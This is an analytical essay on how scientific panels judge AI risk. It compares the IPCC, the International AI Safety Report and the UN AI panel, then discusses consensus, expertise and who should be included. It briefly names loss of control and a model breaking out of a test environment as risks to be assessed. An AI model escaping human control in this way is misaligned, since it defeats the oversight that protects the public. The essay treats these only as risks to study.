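Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to them. It also gives every government something close to a veto over the summary, which is the part most people read. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of the report on cutting emissions. The full report kept the material, so the evidence was less prominent but unchanged.

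IPCC authors also grade their findings in fixed terms. They express confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high", based on how good and how consistent the evidence is. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Readers can use these terms to follow how opinion changed over decades. The IPCC considered it "likely" in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. By 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

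### Why AI is harder to assess

Climate scientists share a physical theory and more than a century of temperature records, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what future systems will do, and the systems change while a panel is writing about them. Writing on the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

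Much of the evidence is also private, because outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A review lasting several years would be out of date by the time it was published, so the rules for the safety report allow its writers to use good sources that have not been peer reviewed.

The future course of both climate change and AI risk depends on what people decide to do. The IPCC describes several paths for emissions, so scientists who disagree about politics can still agree on how much warming each would cause. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) traced many disagreements about AI risk to different expectations about what society will do to limit it, how well those measures will work and how fast AI will improve. Scenarios can separate political choices from the science, but experts would still disagree about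 how dangerous a given level of AI capability is.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific report. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it and provides much of the administrative staff. The interim version had 75 contributors, the January 2025 edition had 96, and the February 2026 edition had more than 100.

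The UK government said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the rules for its international report on AI safety, but the rules give one scientist, the chair, much of the power that governments have in the IPCC. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each participating country nominates one adviser to comment on drafts. If the advisers can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

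Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, used this right in 2024. He thought the interim report's tone was too negative and wanted an assessment of AI's effects on fundamental rights. Readers can see from a signed objection like this who disagreed and about what. They learn much less from the contributors' joint statement that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", although the chapters do describe where opinions differ. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* lists some of the disputed points in the interim report, including the likelihood of mass unemployment, terrorism that uses AI, and loss of control over the technology. The experts broadly agreed that governments should prioritize understanding AI better.

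Many of the advisers are government officials. The UK government's July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*, includes France's national coordinator for AI and an adviser at the European AI Office. Members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. Bengio's control over the wording as chair makes this credible, but it also means that readers rely heavily on his judgement. He has signed the best-known statements about extinction. Others on the team see AI very differently, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that it is a "normal technology".

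The United States did not back the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition had an adviser from the US Department of Commerce, and the July 2025 list of advisers still named one of the department's lawyers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements, as the United States did elsewhere that winter.

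Under IPCC rules, a government could have kept a sentence out of the summary by refusing to approve it. The US refusal did not stop publication of the safety report, which was never presented as representing governments' views. However, the report may now have less influence in the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2025 International AI Safety Report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four in the 2026 edition to focus on "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the new UN panel, would cover the wider concerns.

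This is a sensible division of labour if policymakers read both panels' work. But the 2026 edition came out in early February, days before the UN panel had any members. The change also took the report further from the assessment of rights that Seoighe had asked for. Marietje Schaake, one of the senior advisers, had welcomed the interim report and called for action on present harms such as bias and disinformation, as well as preparation for more powerful systems. A minister who reads only the newer edition could easily conclude that bias is minor or already solved.

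Discrimination became less prominent in the EU code of practice in much the same way. The 2026 writers included Charlotte Stix, Shalaleh Rismani and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who have all worked on connecting safety with ethics, so the narrower scope in this case was not the result of leaving one community out. People from both communities can help write a report whose scope somebody else has decided.

### Choosing the UN panel

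The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. A draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) described an open call for candidates, from whom the Secretary-General would recommend 40 based on their expertise, range of disciplines, and balance of regions and sexes. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

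The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and the other 72 member states not voting. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian state institutions. Ukraine could not reject only that expert because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

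The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, a far higher share than in the Delphi study. The regional balance is less striking by place of work. For example, the UN lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, but the 2025 safety report lists her as a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Most members are scientists or engineers, but the panel also includes doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who co-chairs it with Bengio.

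At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio and Heidari, had also worked on the safety report as writers or advisers. The panel cites the report repeatedly, and both say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Agreement between the two panels therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations.

### What "broad consensus" means

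The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and expects the first full report in 2027. The members say the preliminary report represents "a broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. They call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

These terms do not show how disagreement is spread across a report's findings. Suppose a report contains 100 findings and each of 40 panel members rejects five, making 200 rejections in total. If the rejections are spread evenly, each finding has two opponents and 38 supporters. If they all fall on the same ten findings, half the panel rejects those ten and everyone supports the other 90. The same disclaimer would be true in both cases, and in the second, readers could not tell which ten findings to doubt.

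At the launch, Ressa described stronger agreement than this, calling the findings "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The written disclaimer is the safer guide to how far the members agreed. The panel's report describes disputes among researchers, but does not name members who dissented or give the level of support for each finding.

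| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau of scientists, mainly from governments' nominations | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes, and the General Assembly appoints |
| Who settles the wording | Governments, with the authors, for the summary | The chair | The 40 members |
| What happens to dissent | A government can have its view recorded | Under the 2024 rules, an adviser can have a view noted | The first report names no dissenters |

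The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different procedure for the panel, with notes of dissent and an advisory council that could amend and approve reports by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Under this rule, a single government could not have blocked a finding, as one government can in the IPCC, but a large bloc could have rewritten one. After the vote in February, the British delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish their procedures.

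The panel also has no equivalent of the IPCC's graded terms. Its members write, for example, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept that sentence. On the IPCC's scale, the first would have to write "exceptionally unlikely" and the second "about as likely as not". Using "may" made agreement easier partly because members did not have to say how likely catastrophe is, the question on which forecasters in earlier studies disagreed most.

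Speed probably affected the report's quality too. Ressa said the members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote it in about a month and a half. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but the chapter it summarises says 1940. Two rounds of outside review would probably have caught this trivial mistake, along with any more serious ones.

### The harms each panel covers

The table shows which subjects each panel discusses as topics in their own right.

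| Subject | Safety report, 2025 | Safety report, 2026 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, loss of control, effects on jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Yes | Yes | Briefly, as a gap in the evidence |
| Bias, privacy, the environment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes | No | In passing |
| Children's rights and safety | No | No | Yes |
| Languages and cultures that AI serves badly | No | No | Yes |

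The UN panel's wider membership may explain the last row. Panel members describe a machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An error like this could kill a patient even if no model escapes human control, and a panel working only in English might never hear of it.

But the UN panel's report covers all this, and AI's benefits, in about 45 pages before the references, compared with about 150 for the 2026 safety report. Many subjects get only a few sentences. The report doesn't cover military AI, because the founding resolution limits the panel to civilian matters. That limit may have helped states agree to create the panel, but it prevents the only permanent UN body that assesses the science from considering some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

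### The gaps the UN panel admits

The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains in productivity on particular tasks will add up to growth across the economy
- how AI will affect employment
- how much AI helps people outside governments to make biological or chemical weapons
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
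- whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work
- how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in culture and democracy

The panel cites a US study in which jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others. Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the studies also examined different workers and outcomes, so the countries may differ less than they appear to.

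Forecasts for the whole economy differ even more. Economists with conservative forecasts expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. These figures rest on different assumptions about how much work AI will take over, so a panel can't reconcile them by negotiating over wording.

The members also acknowledge that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries. A panel with eight African members can point out that studies of African workers are missing, but it has no findings about those workers to summarise.

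### Whether science and policy can be separated

Journalists at the launch asked why the panel made no recommendations. One from Agence France-Presse argued that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to do enough about it. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and that the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries was partly an example of this. The UN therefore gave the science to the panel and the policy discussion to a separate forum. Ressa added that a report without policy advice can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

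The separation is useful but incomplete. The panel's members make a policy judgement when they say the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of whole systems. Even for a purely factual report, someone has to decide which harms deserve a chapter. The decisions to drop bias from the safety report and add children's rights to the UN one could not have been based on scientific evidence alone.

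### Agreeing on what to study

Experts who disagree about AI risk may still agree on what to research. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore, and the organisers published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* the following month. A small committee drafted the text, and participants commented on it before, during and after the meeting. *The Singapore Consensus* sorts research problems into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

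The participants included people from leading American and Chinese institutions. They agreed partly because agreeing committed them to little. A company, for example, can support better tests without promising to act on the results. The document also identifies research that rivals have reason to share, much as competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information. But the organisers had chosen safety as the subject, so the meeting could not establish whether safety research matters more than other research, such as work on discrimination.

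Rishi Bommasani, one of the safety report's writers, argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that many bodies produce evidence on AI and a few summarise it, but none has the job of forming a consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, take on that job, starting with small trials based on lessons from the IPCC.

Bommasani anticipated two objections: that AI researchers disagree too much, and that the conference should not be involved in policy. The first is not decisive, since a good process can also identify where people disagree. The second is harder to answer because AI policy involves law, economics and the experience of affected people as well as knowledge of how models work, and NeurIPS selects only for the last of these. Many of its authors also work for the companies that a policy would regulate. NeurIPS could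 invite lawyers and social scientists to take part, but its authority in machine learning would then be a weaker reason for choosing it over the UN. A conference would still have one advantage over both panels, because it could poll thousands of researchers and publish the level of support for each finding.

### From Geneva to the Paris Call

The UN panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society to discuss cooperation, but it cannot make binding rules. IISD (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres set safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as its priorities. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Kawamori interviewed one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who said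 developing countries worried that they might fall too far behind to catch up. For these countries, being left out of AI is itself a serious risk, and emphasizing red lines does little to reduce it.

A smaller group made more specific promises on 9 November, when six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

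The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. According to the UN panel, the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the call covers part of the American industry, but those companies could withdraw without breaking any law.

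## Who should be included, and when agreement counts as evidence

When a scientific panel reports a consensus, it offers that agreement as a reason to believe its findings. Most readers can't check the underlying research, so they need another way to judge whether the agreement is good evidence and whether the right people took part.

### When agreement is a reason to believe

The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a consensus supports a claim when the best explanation of the agreement is that the people who agree know the claim to be true. Agreement often has other explanations. The people who agree may have been lucky, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch, or they may share a bias that none of them notices. They may also have reasons to agree that have nothing to do with the truth. In 1956, for example, leading American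 geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Shared standards:** the members mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence.
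- **Varied evidence:** several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity:** the members differ in background, employer and interests.

Vague wording can make agreement look deeper than it is. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates signed a document whose key terms, such as "reproductive rights", each country could interpret in its own way. Similarly, people who estimate the chance of human "disempowerment" without agreeing on what it means can seem to agree when they have different outcomes in mind.

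Miller uses a thought experiment to argue that who collected the evidence matters even when the evidence is varied. Statistical studies of smokers' families and chemical studies of smoke all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but we then learn that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim does.

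Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a later survey of the debate, describes a reply by the philosopher Jacob Stegenga. He thinks that stricter methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose as diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to hold everyone to those methods. Stegenga is probably right about subjects with strict methods. For example, people can trust the proof that two fairness criteria conflict even if the mathematicians who accept it are not a diverse group. Forecasts of catastrophe have no comparable method, so it matters more who makes them.

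Even a diverse group can agree on a mistake. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists doubted that bacteria could survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely independent, but all favoured the same wrong answer. Forecasts of very capable AI could be wrong in a similar way. A worried researcher, a company raising money and an investor who owns its shares might all have reasons to expect such AI soon.

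### Ten independent judgements and ten copies

Agreement among ten experts can be much stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, or no stronger. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten experts judges such claims correctly 60% of the time, whether they are true or false. One expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises its probability from 50% to 60%. Each further independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each independent rejection divides them by 1.5.

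| How the ten experts judged | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One judged it true and nine copied | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| All judged independently: eight for, two against | 1.5⁶, or 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| All judged independently: ten for | 1.5¹⁰, or 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

Ten independent experts with two dissenters provide much stronger evidence than ten who agree unanimously because nine of them copied.

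An expert's agreement can count as separate evidence even if they have read another expert's reasons. For example, a colleague who reads the first expert's reasons critically might agree 90% of the time if the claim were true but only 60% of the time if it were false. Their agreement would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), as much as a fully independent judgement with the same rates would. Coady (2006) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. For instance, someone who is good at choosing whom to copy might add a little evidence without examining the claim. But an outsider would need some reason to think that the copier had chosen well.

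*Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry on the mathematics of group decisions, explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, concepts or methods. AI Impacts surveys researchers separately, but many of them have probably seen the same test results and read the same arguments. Their answers therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgements would, though nobody knows how much less.

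### Leaving dissent visible

Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when the group includes a minority that the others can't dismiss. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which members openly agree to let a claim stand as the group's position because they deliberated well, even though some of them may still think it false. Governments and journalists often treat a divided panel as a failed one, which Beatty and Moore think does harm because it gives scientists a motive to hide their disagreements, as the geneticists did in 1956.

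Kosolosky and Van Bouwel (2014), in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, object that this expects too much of minorities, who may never agree that they got a fair hearing. In some disputes, no position persuades even half of the group. The sceptics and concerned experts who argued about extinction for eight weeks could describe each other's views quite accurately, but it is hard to imagine either side accepting the other's probability as its own.

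A minority report requires less of dissenters. In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that groups without a consensus should publish the majority's conclusions and the dissenters' reasons together, as the US Supreme Court does. Her best example of what happens without a minority report is the IPCC's 2007 report. The panel could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so it left that contribution out, and the sea later rose well above its projections. A minority report could have shown readers that some scientists expected a larger rise.

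Experts may rarely use the option of writing a minority report. The US National Institutes of Health ran medical consensus panels from 1977 to 2013 that allowed minority statements, but only three of their more than 160 reports included one. The experts may have agreed, or they may have been reluctant to dissent publicly from their colleagues. Dang also argues that minority reports are unlikely to publicise fringe views if the members respond to reasons and care about the truth, but that requires somebody to choose such members.

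How much agreement a group needs also depends on its task. Landemore and Page argue in *Deliberation and disagreement* that consensus is a good goal for a group solving a problem, but a poor sign that a group making a prediction should stop deliberating. By that reasoning, engineers designing a safeguard should try to agree on one, while forecasters estimating the chance that it fails should report the range of their estimates.

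### Expertise in harms that have not happened

People claim a place in decisions about AI risk because they have expertise, build the technology, could be harmed by it, or represent the public.

Expertise, which seems the simplest ground for including someone, comes in several kinds. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with practitioners without being able to do it. Notes on their 2007 book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), also list weaker kinds, including "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess.

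None of these depends on holding a degree. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists predicted that the contamination would soon fall, but they were wrong because the local soils behaved differently from those they had studied. The farmers knew the land and how their sheep grazed it, but the scientists made little use of this knowledge. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers deserved a hearing because they were experts, though uncertified, and not because they were members of the public. Their theory therefore supports more outside involvement in some cases and less in others. Wynne (2008), the sociologist who studied the farmers, complains that Collins and Evans's discussion of his work contains important misconceptions.

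People who build AI models are experts in building them, but nobody has experienced losing control of a model more capable than its makers, so nobody is an expert in that. Outsiders can't use track records to decide whom to trust either, because they can't check forecasts of extinction against the outcome. By contrast, Goldman points out that ordinary people can't predict an eclipse a century ahead, but those alive on the day can see whether the astronomer was right, and so learn whom to trust.

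The best reply is to divide the harm into steps that resemble things people already understand. Security engineers can judge whether a model could break out of a test environment, specialists in human factors whether its operators would notice, and political scientists whether governments would respond in time. Collins and Evans call experience from a neighbouring field "referred expertise". A Physics World reviewer thought their book neglected it, arguing that a physicist from another field would review a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had only learned to talk like a specialist.

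Somebody still has to decide which fields are close enough. American Scientist raises this objection using *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, an American lawsuit over whether a drug had caused birth defects. Judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, chemistry and statistical analyses of earlier studies, and the specialists disagreed about which mattered. According to the magazine, Collins and Evans's scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant, but less well when many compete. AI risk is an extreme case of competing specialties. A panel with an expert for each step also has nobody who is expert in the whole sequence, and it can easily miss a step.

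### What exposure to harm gives people

Affected people may know something that others don't, and they may have a right to take part regardless of what they know. A person can accept either of these arguments for including them without accepting the other.

The argument from knowledge comes from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed. The theory usually holds that people with little power can come to see things that those above them miss, because they deal every day with rules that others made. They have to work out this understanding, often together, by thinking about what they have in common, because being poor or badly treated does not automatically provide it.

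Miller gives examples of mistakes in research that was not diverse enough. In the 1920s, the US government gave newly arrived immigrants intelligence tests that assumed knowledge of American culture. A test designer who had grown up in America could easily mistake unfamiliarity with that culture for low intelligence, while an immigrant would probably have noticed the problem at once. A Tigrinya speaker has the same advantage over an English-speaking engineer in judging a machine translation.

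The strongest objection to standpoint theory is that people don't learn how common a harm is or what caused it just by suffering it. Affected people also disagree with one another, as blind people and wheelchair users did over robotaxis in San Francisco. Defenders of the theory can accept both points. A rejected job applicant may know exactly which gap in their work history a hiring program misread, even without knowing how often the program makes mistakes. Researchers can then test whether it makes the same mistake with other people. Affected people's knowledge is most useful while researchers are still choosing what to measure, but project leaders consult them least often at that stage.

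The argument from rights rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is attractive because people don't have to prove that they know anything to be included. But it is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Keeping a model private may affect only a company's staff and customers, while releasing it for anyone to download could affect almost anybody. Including everyone who *might* be affected would give nearly all people a say in almost every decision.

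One way to apply the principle that affected people should have a say is to match their influence to what they stand to lose, perhaps with a veto for those in serious danger and a hearing for those who face an inconvenience. This works for decisions about a food charity or a city's taxis. It works less well for advanced AI, because people disagree about the stakes. Someone who thinks a new model could cause human extinction will want all of humanity to have a say in whether a company trains it. Someone who finds that absurd will think of the users, the workers it might replace and the people living near the data centre. They would have to resolve much of their disagreement about risk before they could agree on who should take part in the decision.

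Future people make the problem even harder. Many AI safety researchers care about extinction partly because it would prevent all later generations from existing, but nobody can ask those generations what they want. If a representative cast one vote for each future person, those votes could easily outnumber the votes of everyone alive, and all of them would express the representative's own opinions. One representative might want to slow AI down in case it ends human history, while another might want to speed it up because it might cure diseases. A more modest option is to give future people an advocate but no votes, as Wales does with its Future Generations Commissioner. Public bodies must answer the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them if they have good reason.

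### Democratic authority over acceptable risk

Two people can accept the same estimate of a risk and still disagree about whether the benefits justify it, and no experiment can show which of them is right. The democratic argument is that people who have to live with a risk are equals, so they or their elected representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For this reason, Collins and Evans want to separate expertise from the political right to decide a question, which citizens can have without being experts of any kind.

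If the public knows too little about AI, as critics usually reply, that is a reason to inform people before they decide. It does not show that experts have better values. A more serious objection is that voters can accept a risk on behalf of people who have no vote. Americans could elect a government that tolerates a 1% chance of a global catastrophe, although most of the people who would die live elsewhere. A majority could also approve a useful system whose mistakes fall almost entirely on a minority.

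Within a country, constitutional rights and anti-discrimination law offer minorities some protection from this. Treaties could offer similar protection between countries, but they bind only the governments that join, and the states with the most advanced AI have the least need to join. The democratic argument therefore justifies a national government's authority over risks to its own people, but not the risks it imposes on everyone else.

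Organisers can also undermine public deliberation before it starts by framing it as a clash between opposing positions. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong call this "misidentified dissent" in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*. For example, if a city held a hearing on whether robotaxis were safe or unsafe, a wheelchair user who wanted the cars to have ramps would not fit on either side.

Some advocates of public involvement want the public to deliberate about estimates of risk as well as how much risk is acceptable. Collins and Evans, in *STS as science or politics?*, warn that democratising science in this way invites the scepticism about experts that now dominates politics in the United States and elsewhere. Their warning applies more strongly to estimates of a sensor's failure rate than to forecasts of AI takeover, because experts have earned less trust on AI takeover.

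### What developers know and what they stand to gain

Developers can test models that nobody else has seen and know about failures they have not published, so a panel that excluded them would often be discussing outdated systems. They are also responsible for the consequences of their models, which is a reason to make them answer questions and may be a reason to let them take part.

The obvious objection is that developers profit more from some answers than from others. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap may be innocent, because companies may fund studies of drugs that already look promising. But a reader who sees only the published conclusions cannot tell how large that part is.

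Other researchers have financial interests too. Goldman notes that a whole field may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. Both safety and ethics researchers find it easier to raise money when the dangers they study seem serious. Developers' interests are larger, since a developer may have billions of dollars at stake in a single release.

A good compromise is to let developers give evidence but not write the conclusions. According to Kosolosky and Van Bouwel, the National Institutes of Health modelled its consensus panels on a court, with the panellists as the jury. Panellists were supposed to be respected in their fields but have no financial or career interest in the question. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that international panels draw on companies' knowledge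 while avoiding conflicts of interest.

A disinterested jury knows less than its witnesses do and may not realise when they have left something out. Boeing's regulator, for example, could not ask about a simulator test it had never heard of. A panel on AI would need the legal power to demand developers' test results, which neither international panel has.

### What social scientists add

The harm an AI system does depends partly on what people do with it. Operators may ignore an alarm, employers may follow a score without reading the application, and companies may cut corners when a rival is about to release a better model. A psychologist, a sociologist or an economist is more likely than a programmer to know how often people behave in these ways. Boeing misjudged human behavior when it estimated how quickly pilots would respond.

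Yet there is only weak evidence that adding disciplines changes estimates of AI risk. Experts' fields made little difference to forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, or to severity ratings in Bo and colleagues' survey. Judging by these results, adding 50 sociologists to a survey of computer scientists would probably not change the average much.

But those experts were answering questions somebody else had written. Miller's argument suggests that diversity helps most at an earlier stage, because a group of similar people may never think of an alternative explanation or notice that its wording is loaded. This benefit is hard to measure because nobody can count the mistakes a group avoided. A fair test would give the same system to several mixed teams and several purely technical ones, let each team decide which harms to look for, and compare their lists with what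 went wrong after release.

Mixing disciplines also has drawbacks, because specialists who use "risk" or "harm" in different senses may appear to agree when they don't. That would break Miller's condition of shared standards. Miller's survey cites psychological studies in which group discussion brought people closer to the truth and others in which it made groups more extreme. Some philosophers conclude that it is better to collect individual judgements and combine them. A panel could do both, by discussing which questions to ask and then having each member answer alone.

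Legitimacy is a separate reason for inclusion. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) want the scientific profession, like any other, to be more diverse as a matter of social justice. That argument would hold even if diversity never changed a finding. But it does little to settle which disciplines belong on a panel, and a sociologist does not represent the people a system affects. The main reason to include social scientists in AI risk assessment is that the estimates depend on human behaviour. That reason is strong enough without the claim that they make a panel more democratic.

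### Estimating risk and deciding how much to accept

Many people would resolve these competing claims by having experts estimate the risks and the public or its representatives decide what level is tolerable. The United Nations has done something like this for radiation since 1955. A scientific committee assesses the sources and effects of radiation, and other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to set safety standards. Velasco and colleagues believe this separation has helped the committee stay neutral and keep governments' trust. For AI, a legislature might set the highest acceptable probability that a model causes mass deaths, and experts would judge whether a particular model was below it.

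The main philosophical objection concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists can't decide whether they have enough evidence for a claim without considering how bad it would be to be wrong. If she is right, experts make value judgements before the public sees any estimate.

Suppose tests suggest a 10% chance that a model would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and evaluators have to report the model as "safe" or "unsafe". If wrongly clearing it would be *r* times as bad as wrongly blocking it, they should call it unsafe whenever that chance is above 1/(1 + *r*). Evaluators who think the two mistakes are equally bad have a threshold of 50% and will call the model safe. Those who think wrongly clearing it would be 20 times as bad have a threshold of about 4.8% and will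 call it unsafe. Both groups accept the 10% estimate and disagree only about values, but a minister who reads the one-word verdict will take it for a scientific finding.

In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that scientists report the probability and leave the verdict to others. In this example, the evaluators would report 10%. This is good advice, and it removes the most obvious value judgement. But the evaluators also made choices to reach that 10%, such as which tests to trust, when to stop testing and what to do with doubtful results. The IPCC reported numbers for sea-level rise that were too low because it had decided to leave out the melting ice sheets.

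These choices often harm people other than those who benefit from them. Miller describes how the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner distinguish risks to producers from risks to the public. A developer that demands very strong proof before it calls its model dangerous is less likely to delay a harmless product, but more likely to release a harmful one. The developer loses money when a product is delayed, but the public suffers most of the harm from a dangerous release, so the developer should not set the standard of proof alone.

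Experts also need to know what they are estimating. Dobbe and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what a word like "safe" means for a particular system, and that the public has as much right as engineers to take part in that decision.

Estimates can still rest on evidence if these objections are right. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence scientists require, but not to count as evidence themselves, so wanting a model to be safe gives an evaluator no more reason to think that it is. But the objections do undermine a division of labour in which the public simply waits for the experts' estimate. Representatives of the public would have to say at the start which harms matter and which mistakes are worse, and the experts would have to show how their own choices affected the result. In the weapons example, they might report that the 10% estimate falls to 4% without the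 two least reliable tests and rises to 18% if those tests get full weight. A legislature with a limit of 5% would then know that its decision depended on whether to trust those two tests, and could ask for better ones.
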